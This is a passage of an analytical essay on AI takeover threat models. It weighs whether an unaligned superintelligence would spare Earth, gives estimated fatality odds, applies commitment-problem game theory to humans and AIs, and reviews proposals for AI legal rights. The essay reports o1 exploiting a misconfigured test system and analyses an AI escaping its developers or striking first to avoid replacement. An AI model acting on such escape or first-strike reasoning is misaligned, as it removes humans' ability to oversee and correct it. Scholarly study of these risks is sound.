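The last step of the argument is that an AI would have no reason to take Earth because it would gain very little by doing so. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) rejects this step. He argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would not have to choose between Earth and the rest of the Solar System, because it could take both. Its decision would depend only on whether the living world contains more energy than the AI would use to collect it.

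He recalls, without rechecking, that burning a square metre of living things releases about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. This ratio is about right for land. Burning all life on Earth would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules, or about 30 years of human energy use. A complete Dyson swarm would collect that much in about 0.05 milliseconds, so living things are a useful fuel only at the very start of an expansion, before anyone has a swarm.

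Soares also argues that a Dyson swarm would freeze the Earth by taking its sunlight. The Earth might not freeze if the swarm were inside its orbit, because the swarm would have to radiate away the energy it used, much of it outward as infrared. But plants cannot grow on infrared, so harvests would still fail.

His other reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real danger to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone well enough to stop them from building a second one.

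Soares compares people to cows and horses. Humans keep cows partly because they cannot yet turn a cow's atoms into something they want more. When cars became more useful than horses, the horse population collapsed, and most of the horses that remain are kept because somebody likes them. An AI might keep humans for the same reason, but their survival would then depend on its affection for them and not on the size of space.

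### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky's reply is a sum. The share of the Sun's light that falls on Earth is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit:

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi D^2} = \frac{(6.4 \times 10^6\ \text{m})^2}{4\,(1.5 \times 10^{11}\ \text{m})^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

Here *R* is the radius of the Earth and *D* its distance from the Sun. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares this share with $77 out of French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he does not.

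Humans might instead be able to pay for the light through trade. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is worse at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

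The example assumes that Sylvania continues to exist. Horses could still pull loads after cars arrived, but their work no longer paid for their hay. Humans seem to be in just as bad a position. An equal share of Earth's sunlight would be about 22 megawatts per person. If computers became as efficient as the 25-watt human brain and received a tenth of that light as power, one person's share could run 87,000 digital minds. Very few people could earn enough to outbid those minds for the energy.

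Earth's sunlight is far more than people need to survive, though. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping everyone alive would take 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of the light that reaches Earth. In the comparison with Arnault's fortune, the $77 falls to less than a twentieth of a cent. Growing the food would need perhaps a hundred times as much energy, which is still only a few cents. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so even in a small Solar System. The Solar System's actual size means that an AI would give up very little by sparing people, but this doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to do so.

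He also has to explain why an AI would want so much sunlight, since an easygoing one might stop at a few gigawatts. He argues that companies profit from AIs that persist with hard problems, so they will keep building more persistent ones. He cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to retrieve a secret by breaking into software that had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, started the software itself and made it output the secret. An easygoing AI might also build helpers that were less easygoing. And if an AI had a hundred different wants, it would have a reason to keep collecting energy even if more energy would always serve only one of them slightly better.

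This shows that some AIs would probably want to expand without limit, which is enough for his argument if nobody stops them. It does not show that they would care only about expansion.

Readers have challenged the comparison with Arnault. He has given around $100 million to charity, or about 0.06 per cent of his fortune, and the same share of the Sun's output is more than a million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Humans would also be asking to keep something they already have, which people tend to treat differently from a request for a gift. Yudkowsky replies that someone who gave $77 each to random causes would run out of money before most possible causes got anything. But humans would hardly be a random cause to an AI that they built and that learned from their writing. Another reader imagines a much later AI with a long line of predecessors, of which humanity is only one. If it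 let humans keep Earth, every AI in between might want a planet too.

### How little concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made the main objection to Soares in the comments under Soares's post. Carl Shulman, who also writes about the long-term effects of AI, agreed with nearly all of it. Christiano estimates that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. He argues that even a very weak preference about whether people live or die would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people already spend more than that on protecting species they will never see or honouring gods they do not believe in.

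He sees several reasons an AI might care slightly about humans. Its preferences might be messy and include some regard for the civilisation that made it. It might also give a tiny weight to anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation, expecting distant minds that reason as it does to do the same for its own goals, an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. Finally, it might suspect that it was in a simulation. People who had kept control of their own AIs could simulate other AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward the ones that treated humans kindly. An AI that took this seriously might spare people just in case.

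One commenter adds that an AI trained on human culture might respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would not want to create humans or octopus people, but it would leave them alone if they already existed.

Soares replies that he was describing an AI that does not care at all, and that Christiano had changed the subject. That is a fair defence of his post. It also means the two sides agree that an indifferent AI would probably kill people, and that an AI with enough concern of the right kind would not. They disagree about how likely such concern is.

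Soares thinks getting an AI to care about humans even slightly, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as getting it to fully share human values. He expects that an AI with slight concern would usually care about something that only resembles humans. People who preserved a wilderness might also redesign it to prevent animals from suffering, and it would no longer be wild. An AI might redesign humans in the same way and end up with a replica of humanity.

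*Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds that an AI may act nicely 95 per cent of the time for reasons unrelated to kindness, so this behaviour does not make it 95 per cent nice. This is a good reason not to rely on how nicely present chatbots behave, but it does not show that AIs are unlikely to care about actual humans. Christiano complained that Soares and Yudkowsky had never given a convincing argument for that claim.

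An AI that cared only slightly about humans could also let them die if saving them became more expensive. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI that would pay a dollar to save your life. That might be enough while Earth still has air and crops. Once industry has ruined them, a dollar would be too little, because air and food would be expensive to produce and you would need a place in a space habitat.

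### Heat from industry

Christiano thinks damage to the climate from rapid industrial growth is a more likely cause of death than a Dyson swarm, and much more important. Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which a planet, like a probe, has to radiate away. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, at an average temperature of about 288 kelvin. Since radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, an extra *q* watts per square metre warms the surface by roughly

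$$\Delta T = 288\left[\left(1 + \frac{q}{240}\right)^{1/4} - 1\right]$$

Humanity now uses energy at a rate of 0.037 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. The last column of the table uses the eight-month doubling time from Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury.

| Energy use compared with today | Extra heat (W/m²) | Direct warming | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 3.7 | 1°C | 4.4 years |
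| 1,000 times | 37 | 11°C | 6.6 years |
| 10,000 times | 370 | 76°C | 8.9 years |

The real warming would be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The heating in the first row is about the same as that from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which climate scientists expect to warm the Earth by around 3°C in the long run. A thousandfold increase in energy use would make much of the planet unliveable. Even at 10,000 times present energy use, AI industry would take around 600 years to boil the oceans, and humans would be dead long before then.

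These figures apply to power from nuclear fusion and fission, or from satellites that beam energy down. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since most of the light they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway, but they occupy land. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could move its industry into orbit once it reached perhaps a few dozen times present energy use. It could also build a sunshade. Blocking about 15 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs would cancel the direct warming in the second row, but would do some harm to crops. So in the early years people's survival depends on whether anyone makes the effort to prevent the damage.

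### Share, delay and risk

People arguing about whether Earth is worth taking often mix up three quantities: Earth's share of resources, the delay sparing it would cause, and the danger its people would pose.

Earth's share of the available resources falls as the AI expands. Earth receives 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. Dividing that by the 2 × 10²¹ stars that signals from Earth might eventually reach gives about 2 × 10⁻³¹, far below Christiano's trillionth. Faster expansion would make Earth's share negligible sooner. But when the expansion begins, Earth holds practically all the mines, factories and power stations that exist, and the people on Earth have to live through that period before its share becomes negligible.

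Most of Christiano's estimate comes from delay. He guesses that keeping Earth liveable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year, and says that people who expect very sudden progress should think in hours or days. At the rate Ord estimates galaxies are moving out of reach, an AI delayed by a month would lose about one part in 60 billion of the galaxies it could have reached.

The estimate of a month could be too low. Suppose an AI stops expanding on Earth at 100 times present energy use instead of 10,000, and does the remaining 6.6 doublings in space. If industry doubles as fast in space as on the ground, the AI loses only the time needed to move equipment. If each doubling takes 16 months instead of eight, it loses 4.4 years. Even then, it would lose only about one part in a billion of the galaxies it could eventually reach.

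An AI with a rival could lose much more by pausing to spare people. If two AIs both double in size every eight months and one pauses for a month, the other ends up 9 per cent larger. If they double every month, it ends up twice as large. With the eight-month doubling, a pause of 4.4 years leaves the AI that paused about 100 times smaller than its competitor. Faster growth probably shortens the delay, but an AI in a race falls much further behind with each month it waits. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Going a few days faster gains AI society as a whole almost nothing, but it could give one AI a much larger share of the total.

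It therefore matters whether AIs can coordinate. *On Eating the Sun* suggests that a group of AIs acting together might be somewhat "environmentalist" and avoid steps that are hard to reverse, whereas uncoordinated ones would have more reason to hurry. But AIs could coordinate without including humans, for example by agreeing to divide the Solar System among themselves and ignoring the people in it. One commenter under Soares's post notes that the colonial powers fought one another constantly while they were taking other people's land.

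Humans also become less dangerous to an AI as it grows. They could do serious harm to a small AI that still depends on their power stations, but a large one could guard against them. Shulman suggests several superintelligent police for every person. Ten per person, using 100 watts each, would need 8 terawatts in total, which is less than half of humanity's present energy use and about two parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output. If industry doubles every eight months, a new AI that humans built four years later would also start 64-fold behind.

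If an AI expands quickly, Soares's argument about rival AIs therefore applies only for a short time, unless a new AI could win by being cleverer. The most dangerous time for humans would be the first few years, when Earth is a large share of the resources within the AI's reach, a short delay might make it lose a race, and humans could still threaten it. Either side might also consider striking first during these years.

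### The stated odds

Christiano thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, with a probability "more like" 50 per cent than 99. Besides a race between AIs, he worries that a weak AI might kill many people during the takeover, or carry out threats to make the rest back down. He also thinks an AI might have a more specific goal than gathering resources, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre.

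In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a one in three chance that it would kill everyone. He later lowered the first figure to about 20 per cent. ("Misaligned" here means that the AI is acting strongly against its developers' intentions.)

He gave a fuller breakdown in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. If AIs take over, he expects about half of all people to die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. About 15 points of that 25 come from industrial expansion, 4 from AIs that actively want people dead, and about 5 from the takeover itself.

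The industrial part depends mostly on how much AIs care about keeping people alive. Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to do so, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AI might be impatient or caught in an industrial race. It might also fail to act on the motive, since people and organisations are bad at carrying out very small priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to their main business.

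A reader who accepted most of this reasoning put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. He gave about 1 per cent to preferences left over from training, and most of the rest to trade with aliens who might want humans kept alive. Putting his figure into Greenblatt's calculation would make extinction more likely than not. Nobody has measured how much a superintelligence would care about people, so these figures are best read as showing how much the result depends on that one judgement. They all assume that AI has already taken over, so none of them is the overall chance that AI will kill everyone.

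### Alive, in charge of Earth, or able to expand

Humanity could survive and still lose nearly everything else. Greenblatt ranks the ways an AI could spare people by how much of its eventual resources each would use. Uploading them would use the least, perhaps a trillionth by his estimate. Keeping living bodies in shelters would use more, and keeping Earth undamaged would use more still, though probably less than a billionth. An AI that cared very little about people might choose to upload them. Greenblatt counts people as dead if the AI uploads them against their will, or changes them so much that they are effectively someone else.

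An AI that spared humans might still keep them in terrible conditions. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page on the book's website, argues that being kept as historical relics would be horrible. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objects that people who expect AI to care a little about humans should also mention outcomes worse than death, since an AI with distorted concern for humans could keep them in a state they would hate.

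Humans could live comfortably without controlling Earth. Soares's worry about a second superintelligence suggests that an AI would at least want to control what people did with computers, and Shulman's guards would presumably be in every chip factory and laboratory. Greenblatt defines takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power, so his 75 per cent chance that humanity avoids extinction after a takeover is a chance of surviving without control of Earth.

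People also disagree about what counts as a good result. Soares does not rule out a small future for humanity on an asteroid turned into a computer, or in an alien zoo, but he has not thought much about which is more likely because he cares mainly about the rest of the universe. Shulman replies that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die. He says that falsely telling them they almost certainly will die would be like a climate activist saying that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. He adds that people who received only a small share of resources would not have to live with old technology or stay in the Solar System, since avoiding both would take little of what they had.

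He is probably right about how little an AI would give up once it had won, since a thousand nearby stars would be less than a billionth of a billionth of the stars within reach. But slight concern for humans would not be enough to make it give up 1 per cent of everything, which is 10 million times as much as a billionth. Nearby stars are also the first source of fuel and material for anyone racing to the distant ones. An AI that still had rivals might therefore refuse to let humans have Alpha Centauri, even if it would gladly have given it to them after the race.

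## Whether a gap in speed gives either side a reason to strike first

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so two sides that agree on how a war would probably end should be able to find a deal they both prefer. In an example from *AI Rights for Human Safety*, humans and AIs each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of what they are fighting over. Each side can expect to get 40 per cent on average by fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each side more than 40 per cent.

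James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders might miss such a deal. One side may hide its strength or bluff about its willingness to fight, and the other may then offer too little. Or a side may be unable to make its promises believable, because it will later gain by breaking them and nobody can force it to keep them. Political scientists call the second problem a *commitment problem*. A large gap in the speed of expansion could create a severe one, since the slower side can expect to become much weaker.

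### Fighting now or being weak later

A side in decline may start a war even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack. In Fearon's account, it fights because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival is stronger. In 1914, one of his examples, German and Austrian leaders saw Russia's army growing and expected Russia to push harder in the Balkans, which might have broken up Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in exchange for peace, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would have no reason to keep the promise.

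The same problem can arise between humans and a fast-growing AI. Suppose today's resources are worth 1, and the resources available later, after expansion into space, are worth 10. Humans have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today but only a 1 per cent chance later. Whoever wins keeps everything from then on, and fighting today costs humans 0.5. If they fight now, they can expect

$$0.5 \times (1 + 10) - 0.5 = 5$$

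If they keep the peace, the most the AI can give them today is everything that exists, which is worth 1. It can also promise them a large part of the later resources. But once it is strong, it will have no reason to hand over more than humans could expect to win by force, which is 1 per cent of 10. (This assumes that a later war would cost the AI practically nothing.) Peace is therefore worth at most

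$$1 + 10 \times 0.01 = 1.1$$

If the AI would lose anything by fighting, both sides would prefer an equal split, worth 5.5 each, to a war today. Humans reject the split only because they don't believe they would get their half.

Humans would still do better by fighting if their chance of winning fell to 39 per cent, or if the war reduced their payoff by 4, four times the value of everything that exists today. The result is more sensitive to the value of future resources. If these were worth only twice today's, fighting would yield 1 and peace up to 1.02, so peace could be slightly better. Expansion through space makes future resources very large and greatly shifts the balance of strength, so on these assumptions it gives the slower side a strong reason to fight early.

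Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that look different. In one version of his model, two sides share a stream of resources for ever and care about the future almost as much as the present. A sudden, lasting shift then leads to war if

$$\Delta\,(1 - d) > d$$

where Δ is the fall in the weakening side's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the resources that a war destroys. For a fall from 50 per cent to 1, a war would have to destroy about a third of everything, permanently, before peace was possible. Even a terrible war on Earth would leave the stars untouched. To a side that mainly wants the stars, *d* would be close to zero, and a small shift in strength could be enough.

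### When a small share is nearly enough

These calculations assume that each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the one before, but most people would probably be satisfied with far less than half the galaxy. Suppose humans value control of everything at 1, extinction at 0, and a safe Earth with a tiny share of the rest at 0.99. A war they have an even chance of winning is worth at most 0.5 to them. The AI's promise of a safe Earth is worth 0.99 times the chance that the AI keeps it, so humans should accept if they think that chance is above about 51 per cent.

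Offering humans a bigger share makes almost no difference to how reliable the AI's promise must be. If the AI offered enough to raise the share's value to humans from 0.99 to 0.999, the chance that it keeps its word would still have to be just over 50 per cent. Humans would mainly be comparing that chance with their own chance of winning a war. Even a victory could kill a large part of humanity, so a less reliable promise might be enough. If winning were worth only 0.8, a 41 per cent chance that the AI keeps its word would be enough.

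But humans could do very little later to enforce the promise. With a 1 per cent chance of winning, a later war would be worth only 0.01 to them, so an AI that gave them no more than it had to would leave them barely better off than if they fought. Nearly all the promise's value must therefore come from something other than human strength. The AI might keep its word because it cares slightly about people and would give up very little by sparing Earth, or because other AIs would object if it didn't.

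### What each side might try to prevent

Humans might want to stop an AI before it leaves, while it still depends on their power stations and chip factories. An AI might want to disable humans before they switch it off or build a rival. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, puts numbers on the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. If each side leaves the other alone, both get 3,000. If both attack, both get 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

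The AI can also be the side in decline. If an AI's goals differ somewhat from those of the company that owns it, the company has good reason to replace it with a closer match, and the law allows this. If the AI expects to get nothing from peace, even a 5 per cent chance of escaping is better than waiting. Salib and Goldstein point out that threatening the AI with punishment would achieve little, because it already expects to be shut down. They add that the company gets most of the benefit from replacing the AI, while everyone shares the risk that it fights back.

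Both sides may also gain from surprise. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a fair fight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Powell treats a decision not to attack as a shift in power, since it gives the other side the chance to attack first. In his model, if whichever side attacks first has a 60 per cent chance of winning, at least one side gains by attacking however the resources are divided, unless a war would destroy at least a sixth of them.

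Secrecy adds to the danger. Before going to war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew its army was much better than Russia believed. Proving this might have won concessions, but Russia had no reason to trust Japan's claims, and revealing Japan's war plans would have made them less likely to work. An AI that could escape from its developers would face the same difficulty, because proving it could escape would show them which vulnerability to fix.

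More openness would not always help prevent conflict. Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted, and Powell uses this case to argue that uncertainty can't explain every war. Similarly, people might relax if they learned that an AI would be content with the asteroid belt, but they would have more reason to strike at once if they learned that it wanted everything.

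One human government could also strike first against another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to countries and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one of them builds superintelligence. A country that expected a rival's AI to claim the Solar System might bomb the rival's launch sites, even if the AI itself had no hostile aims.

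### How long each can hurt the other

The dangerous period begins when an AI can seriously hurt humans and ends when humans can no longer seriously hurt it. An AI in orbit that still needs chips from Earth remains vulnerable, so a launch alone does not end the period. Suppose an AI starts with a thousandth of the industry it needs to manage without Earth. It has to double its industry ten times, which takes ten months if each doubling takes a month and almost seven years if each takes eight months.

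A shorter period of growth leaves less time for a quarrel or a false alarm to start a war. If the chance of such a war is 5 per cent a year, the total risk is about 4 per cent over ten months and 29 per cent over seven years of slower growth. An AI that can leave soon also has a good alternative to fighting. It only needs to avoid being stopped for a few months, and attacking humanity might be a much riskier way to do that.

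But a short period also forces humans to decide quickly, and it leaves the AI with little to offer them while they are still strong. In the earlier example, the AI could offer only today's resources before its strength jumped. Suppose the change took longer, and half of the later resources became available in a middle period when humans still had a 45 per cent chance of winning. By fighting then, the AI could expect 55 per cent of the remaining 10, or 5.5, so it could credibly promise to leave humans up to 4.5. With all of today's resources as well, humans would get up to 5.5. That is more than the 5 they could expect from fighting at the start, so the slower change would make peace possible. But replicators grow most in the last few doublings, when humans would be weakest, so an AI would have little to share while humans were still strong.

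The effect of a quick departure therefore depends on what humans expect the AI to do afterwards. If they think it will leave them alone, peace only has to last ten months. But those months are their last chance to stop it if they think it will come back for Earth. Leaving may also end the danger for the AI but not for humans, because it may still be able to reach them when they can no longer reach it.

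Humans might then have to guard Earth indefinitely against an AI that keeps growing. Powell describes this as a separate reason for war, because a state may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy forever would take more resources than trying to remove the threat. This reason applies more to humans than to a large AI, which could guard against people with a small share of its resources.

### Small contracts

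Salib and Goldstein think law could give both sides a reason to keep the peace. In a June 2026 article in the *Virginia Law Review*, they propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Corporations already have these rights, though they aren't human and often want different things from the people they deal with.

A contract not to attack would be useless by itself, because if an AI broke it and destroyed humanity, nobody would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, then make another deal a week later. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 exchanges the total exceeds the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. Peace then becomes the best plan for each side, as long as it expects the other to keep the peace too.

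They think simpler protections, such as a ban on deleting AIs, would be much less reliable. In one version of their model, such a ban works: humans exploit the AI and get 3,500, while the AI obeys and gets 1,500, which is better than the 1,000 it would get from a mutual fight. But if attacking alone brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such ban can keep the peace. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to stop the AI from rebelling, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI might also expect humans to repeal the ban when it became inconvenient, because every benefit to the AI would come at their expense. Trade, by contrast, makes both sides better off, so both have a reason to continue it.

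Applying the trade model to an AI that can leave raises several difficulties. Salib and Goldstein don't discount later gains, and say that doing so would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is small. If the chance that trade will end after each exchange is more than 0.06 per cent, the expected total never reaches 5,000. A planned departure for the stars might well end trade. Fearon makes a similar point about the gunslingers, who can't rely on repeated dealings because a man shot in the back doesn't get another turn.

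The model also fixes the payoff for attacking at 5,000. An AI that could expand through space would keep growing after it removed humans, so peace would be the better choice for it only if trade added more to this growth than removing humans would. That seems plausible early on, when humans own nearly all the factories and launch sites. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable for a long time, even if AIs became better at everything, because an AI's time might be worth more on other tasks. They accept that a sufficiently powerful AI might need nothing from humans and that their proposal would then do little good.

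They also oppose giving AIs a right to copy or improve themselves freely, since either could quickly upset the balance of power. An AI that wants to spread across the galaxy would need at least to copy itself, so the set of rights that looks safest for humans leaves out what such an AI would most want.

### Sharing with minds that multiply

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) shows that a deal could be very unequal and still be good. It compares three ways to divide resources between humans and digital minds that get far more well-being from the same resources: humans get everything, the digital minds get everything, or the digital minds get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent. To someone who wants as much total well-being as possible, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view,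 it may be over 90 per cent as good as humans having everything, because there would be so much to share. For example, 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output is about two billion times the energy humanity uses now.

Shulman and Bostrom think the arrangement would be harder to keep in place. A million digital minds that doubled in number every month would outnumber eight billion people after 13 months. If every mind received an equal basic income, the payments would soon fall below what a human needs to live on, though they might still be enough for a digital mind. If every mind had a vote, the digital majority could rewrite the rules on tax and property and take back the humans' share without violence. People who expected this would have much the same reason to act early as people who expected to lose a war.

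Limits on copying might help. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who wanted to create new minds could be required to set aside money for them first, or that a person and their copies could be required to share one vote. They argue that such limits need not be unfair to digital minds, because humans would probably accept similar ones if they could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste. But someone would have to enforce these rules, and a replicator at another star could copy itself thousands of times before anyone on Earth knew.

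Their more ambitious idea is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to protect the arrangement and that design their successors to want the same. This would solve the commitment problem directly, because the strong side would keep its promise even when it could safely break it. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to design minds to agree to such an arrangement, and note that programmers must choose some preferences anyway. The practical objection seems more serious. Salib and Goldstein start from the fact that nobody can yet reliably give an AI the goals its makers want. Here, the goals would also have to survive many generations of copying and redesign.

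### Earth now for the stars later

Humans and AIs may want different things, which would make a bargain easier to find. Suppose Earth accounts for 90 per cent of what humans want and space for 10 per cent, while for an AI Earth accounts for 1 per cent and space for 99 per cent. If humans keep Earth and the AI takes space, humans get 90 per cent of what they want and the AI gets 99 per cent. Each side could expect only 50 per cent from an evenly matched war, even if the war destroyed nothing.

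The problem with this bargain is that humans would have to complete their side first. They would supply chips, rockets and permission to leave within the first few years, and in return the AI would have to leave Earth alone forever. It would already have everything it needed from humans before anyone could tell whether it meant to do so.

The AI could first develop medicines, or build defences for Earth that humans could operate without it, and leave only when the work was finished. But then it would have to trust humans not to take the work and cancel the launch. Dividing the deal into many small steps would reduce what either side could lose at each step. But if both knew that the launch would end their dealings, each would be tempted to cheat just before it. Expecting that, each might cheat a step earlier, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein describe a similar unravelling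 when AIs expect that humans will eventually withdraw the AIs' protections.

Some steps may also be too big to divide. Fearon discusses territory that makes its owner stronger, such as the small islands that Stalin demanded from Finland in 1939. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. If two sides can trade such land in small enough pieces, each concession changes their strength only slightly and they can avoid war. Powell shows that this can fail if one piece, such as a mountain pass, greatly changes their relative strength. In space, the equivalent might be the first factory that can make computer chips without supplies from Earth. Humans can disable an AI's colony by stopping launches only until that factory opens.

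European powers sometimes eased this commitment problem by letting rivals gain land when one state did, so that the rivals had less reason to attack it. An AI could similarly give humans a set of replicators as good as its own. This would largely remove the problem, as long as the AIs running the humans' replicators stayed loyal to the humans.

Humans also don't clearly own what they would be giving away. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or any other part of space as territory, and it doesn't mention AIs. Humans can instead offer help with leaving and a promise not to interfere, but both lose their value once the AI no longer needs anything from Earth. This is a reason to negotiate early, before there is much to divide.

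Once an AI was at another star, enforcing a deal with it would be very slow. News of a breach near Proxima would take 4.2 years to reach Earth, and a ship sent in reply at 0.1c would take another 42. The same distance would protect humans if holding a place turned out to take far fewer resources than capturing it. A deal that neither side could enforce might then last because neither would gain much by breaking it. Distance would give humans little protection, though, while the AI still had machines close to Earth.

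### Where AIs differ from states

Fearon and Powell wrote about countries, and even there the argument has limits. Fearon thinks that fear of a rival growing stronger probably makes war more likely in combination with other causes, but he cites work arguing that it is rarely enough by itself. He also notes that Europe's leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. The historian A. J. P. Taylor saw a stronger link, and thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as an attempt to stop a rival from growing stronger.

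Losing a war to an AI could be much worse than losing one to a neighbour. Most defeated countries survive and many recover, but Salib and Goldstein assume that humans and AIs would each try to disable the other permanently, because a half-finished attack would invite revenge. This gives both sides more reason to fear a first strike, but it also makes it more dangerous to attempt one and fail.

An AI may not act as a single party. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player and all humans as another, and argue that millions of copies with the same goals might behave like one decision-maker. That could be true in one data centre, but copies that spent decades around different stars might come to want different things, and a promise by one might not bind the others. Humans would have the same problem, since an AI that made peace with one government could still face an attack from another.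 On the other hand, several AIs could enforce agreements between rivals who otherwise have no one to do so, if enough of the AIs wanted people to keep their agreements.

Either side may also care little about distant resources. In the two-period example, humans have a reason to fight only if they value the later resources slightly more than twice as much as today's. Many people probably value them less than that and would not risk a war over them, though they would still have a reason to fight if they expected the AI to take Earth later. An AI might only want to finish a task on Earth, in which case a thousand stars would be worth nothing to it and humans would have to offer something else.

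The decisive shift in power may also come before anyone builds much in space. In the three-stage account described earlier, the contest for Earth largely decides the outcome. An AI could win that contest by outthinking people, taking over their computers or making itself indispensable. Humans would then have a reason to strike while the AI was still in its data centres, and how fast it could spread between stars would matter mainly because it raised the value of winning. If the AI went within a few weeks from being too weak to threaten anyone to being too strong to stop, there might be no time for a war or a bargain.

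## Conflict between settled regions: distance, delay and defence

If nobody strikes first and humans and AIs both settle other stars, humans might hold a few dozen systems near the Sun, surrounded by faster digital settlers. Whether humans could keep them depends mainly on how hard it is to capture a settled system.

A *defence advantage* exists when holding a place takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* notes that mountains help defenders and open ground helps attackers, and that new technology can shift the balance, as the machine gun arguably did in the First World War. The article argues that networks of thousands of small satellites are now shifting the balance in orbit towards defence.

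A defence advantage can make an early claim permanent. If taking a star system requires 100 times the resources its owner has put into defending it, an owner who puts in just over 1 per cent of the system's value ensures that any attacker would use more than the system is worth. If the ratio is only 2, the owner has to put in just over half the value. If attacking takes fewer resources than defending, the slower side can lose even the places it reached first.

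A new colony also needs time to build its defences. Suppose a human colony lands ten years before a digital rival, and the humans' industry doubles every 17 years. If the rival lands with a thousandth of the equipment the humans brought but doubles it every eight months, it would have the larger industry a little over seven years after landing. The humans could prevent this by bringing equally fast replicators.

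### War between galaxies

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an analysis of a war between two galaxies, which Rob Wiblin later explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In his scenario, each side controls every star in its galaxy and has reached the limits of technology. The attacker is in Andromeda and the defender is in the Milky Way, 2.5 million light years away. Millidge considers three weapons.

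The first is a laser powered by many Dyson swarms. A beam of 10³⁵ watts could deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. The target would get no warning, because nothing can travel ahead of the light. But an attacker 2.5 million light years away sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can predict how a star will move over those 5 million years, but not a habitat that changes course at random. Ignoring gravity, a change in speed of one metre per second would shift the habitat by about 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun in that time. If each shot covered a circle 300 kilometres in radius, covering every possible position at 1,000 shots a second would take nearly 9 million years.

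An unsigned critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that such a laser would be much harder to build than Millidge suggests. A beam spreads as it travels, and its radius on arrival is roughly

$$r = \frac{1.22\,\lambda L}{D}$$

where λ is the wavelength, *L* the distance and *D* the width of the mirror. For infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, a 300-kilometre radius requires a mirror about 96 million kilometres wide. Millidge had imagined thousands of kilometres. (The critique's own figure is at least 1,000 times larger than this, which the formula doesn't support for a target of that size.) Many small mirrors around a star could act as one huge mirror, but most of the power would miss the target because of the gaps between them. The objection makes attack harder and so strengthens Millidge's conclusion.

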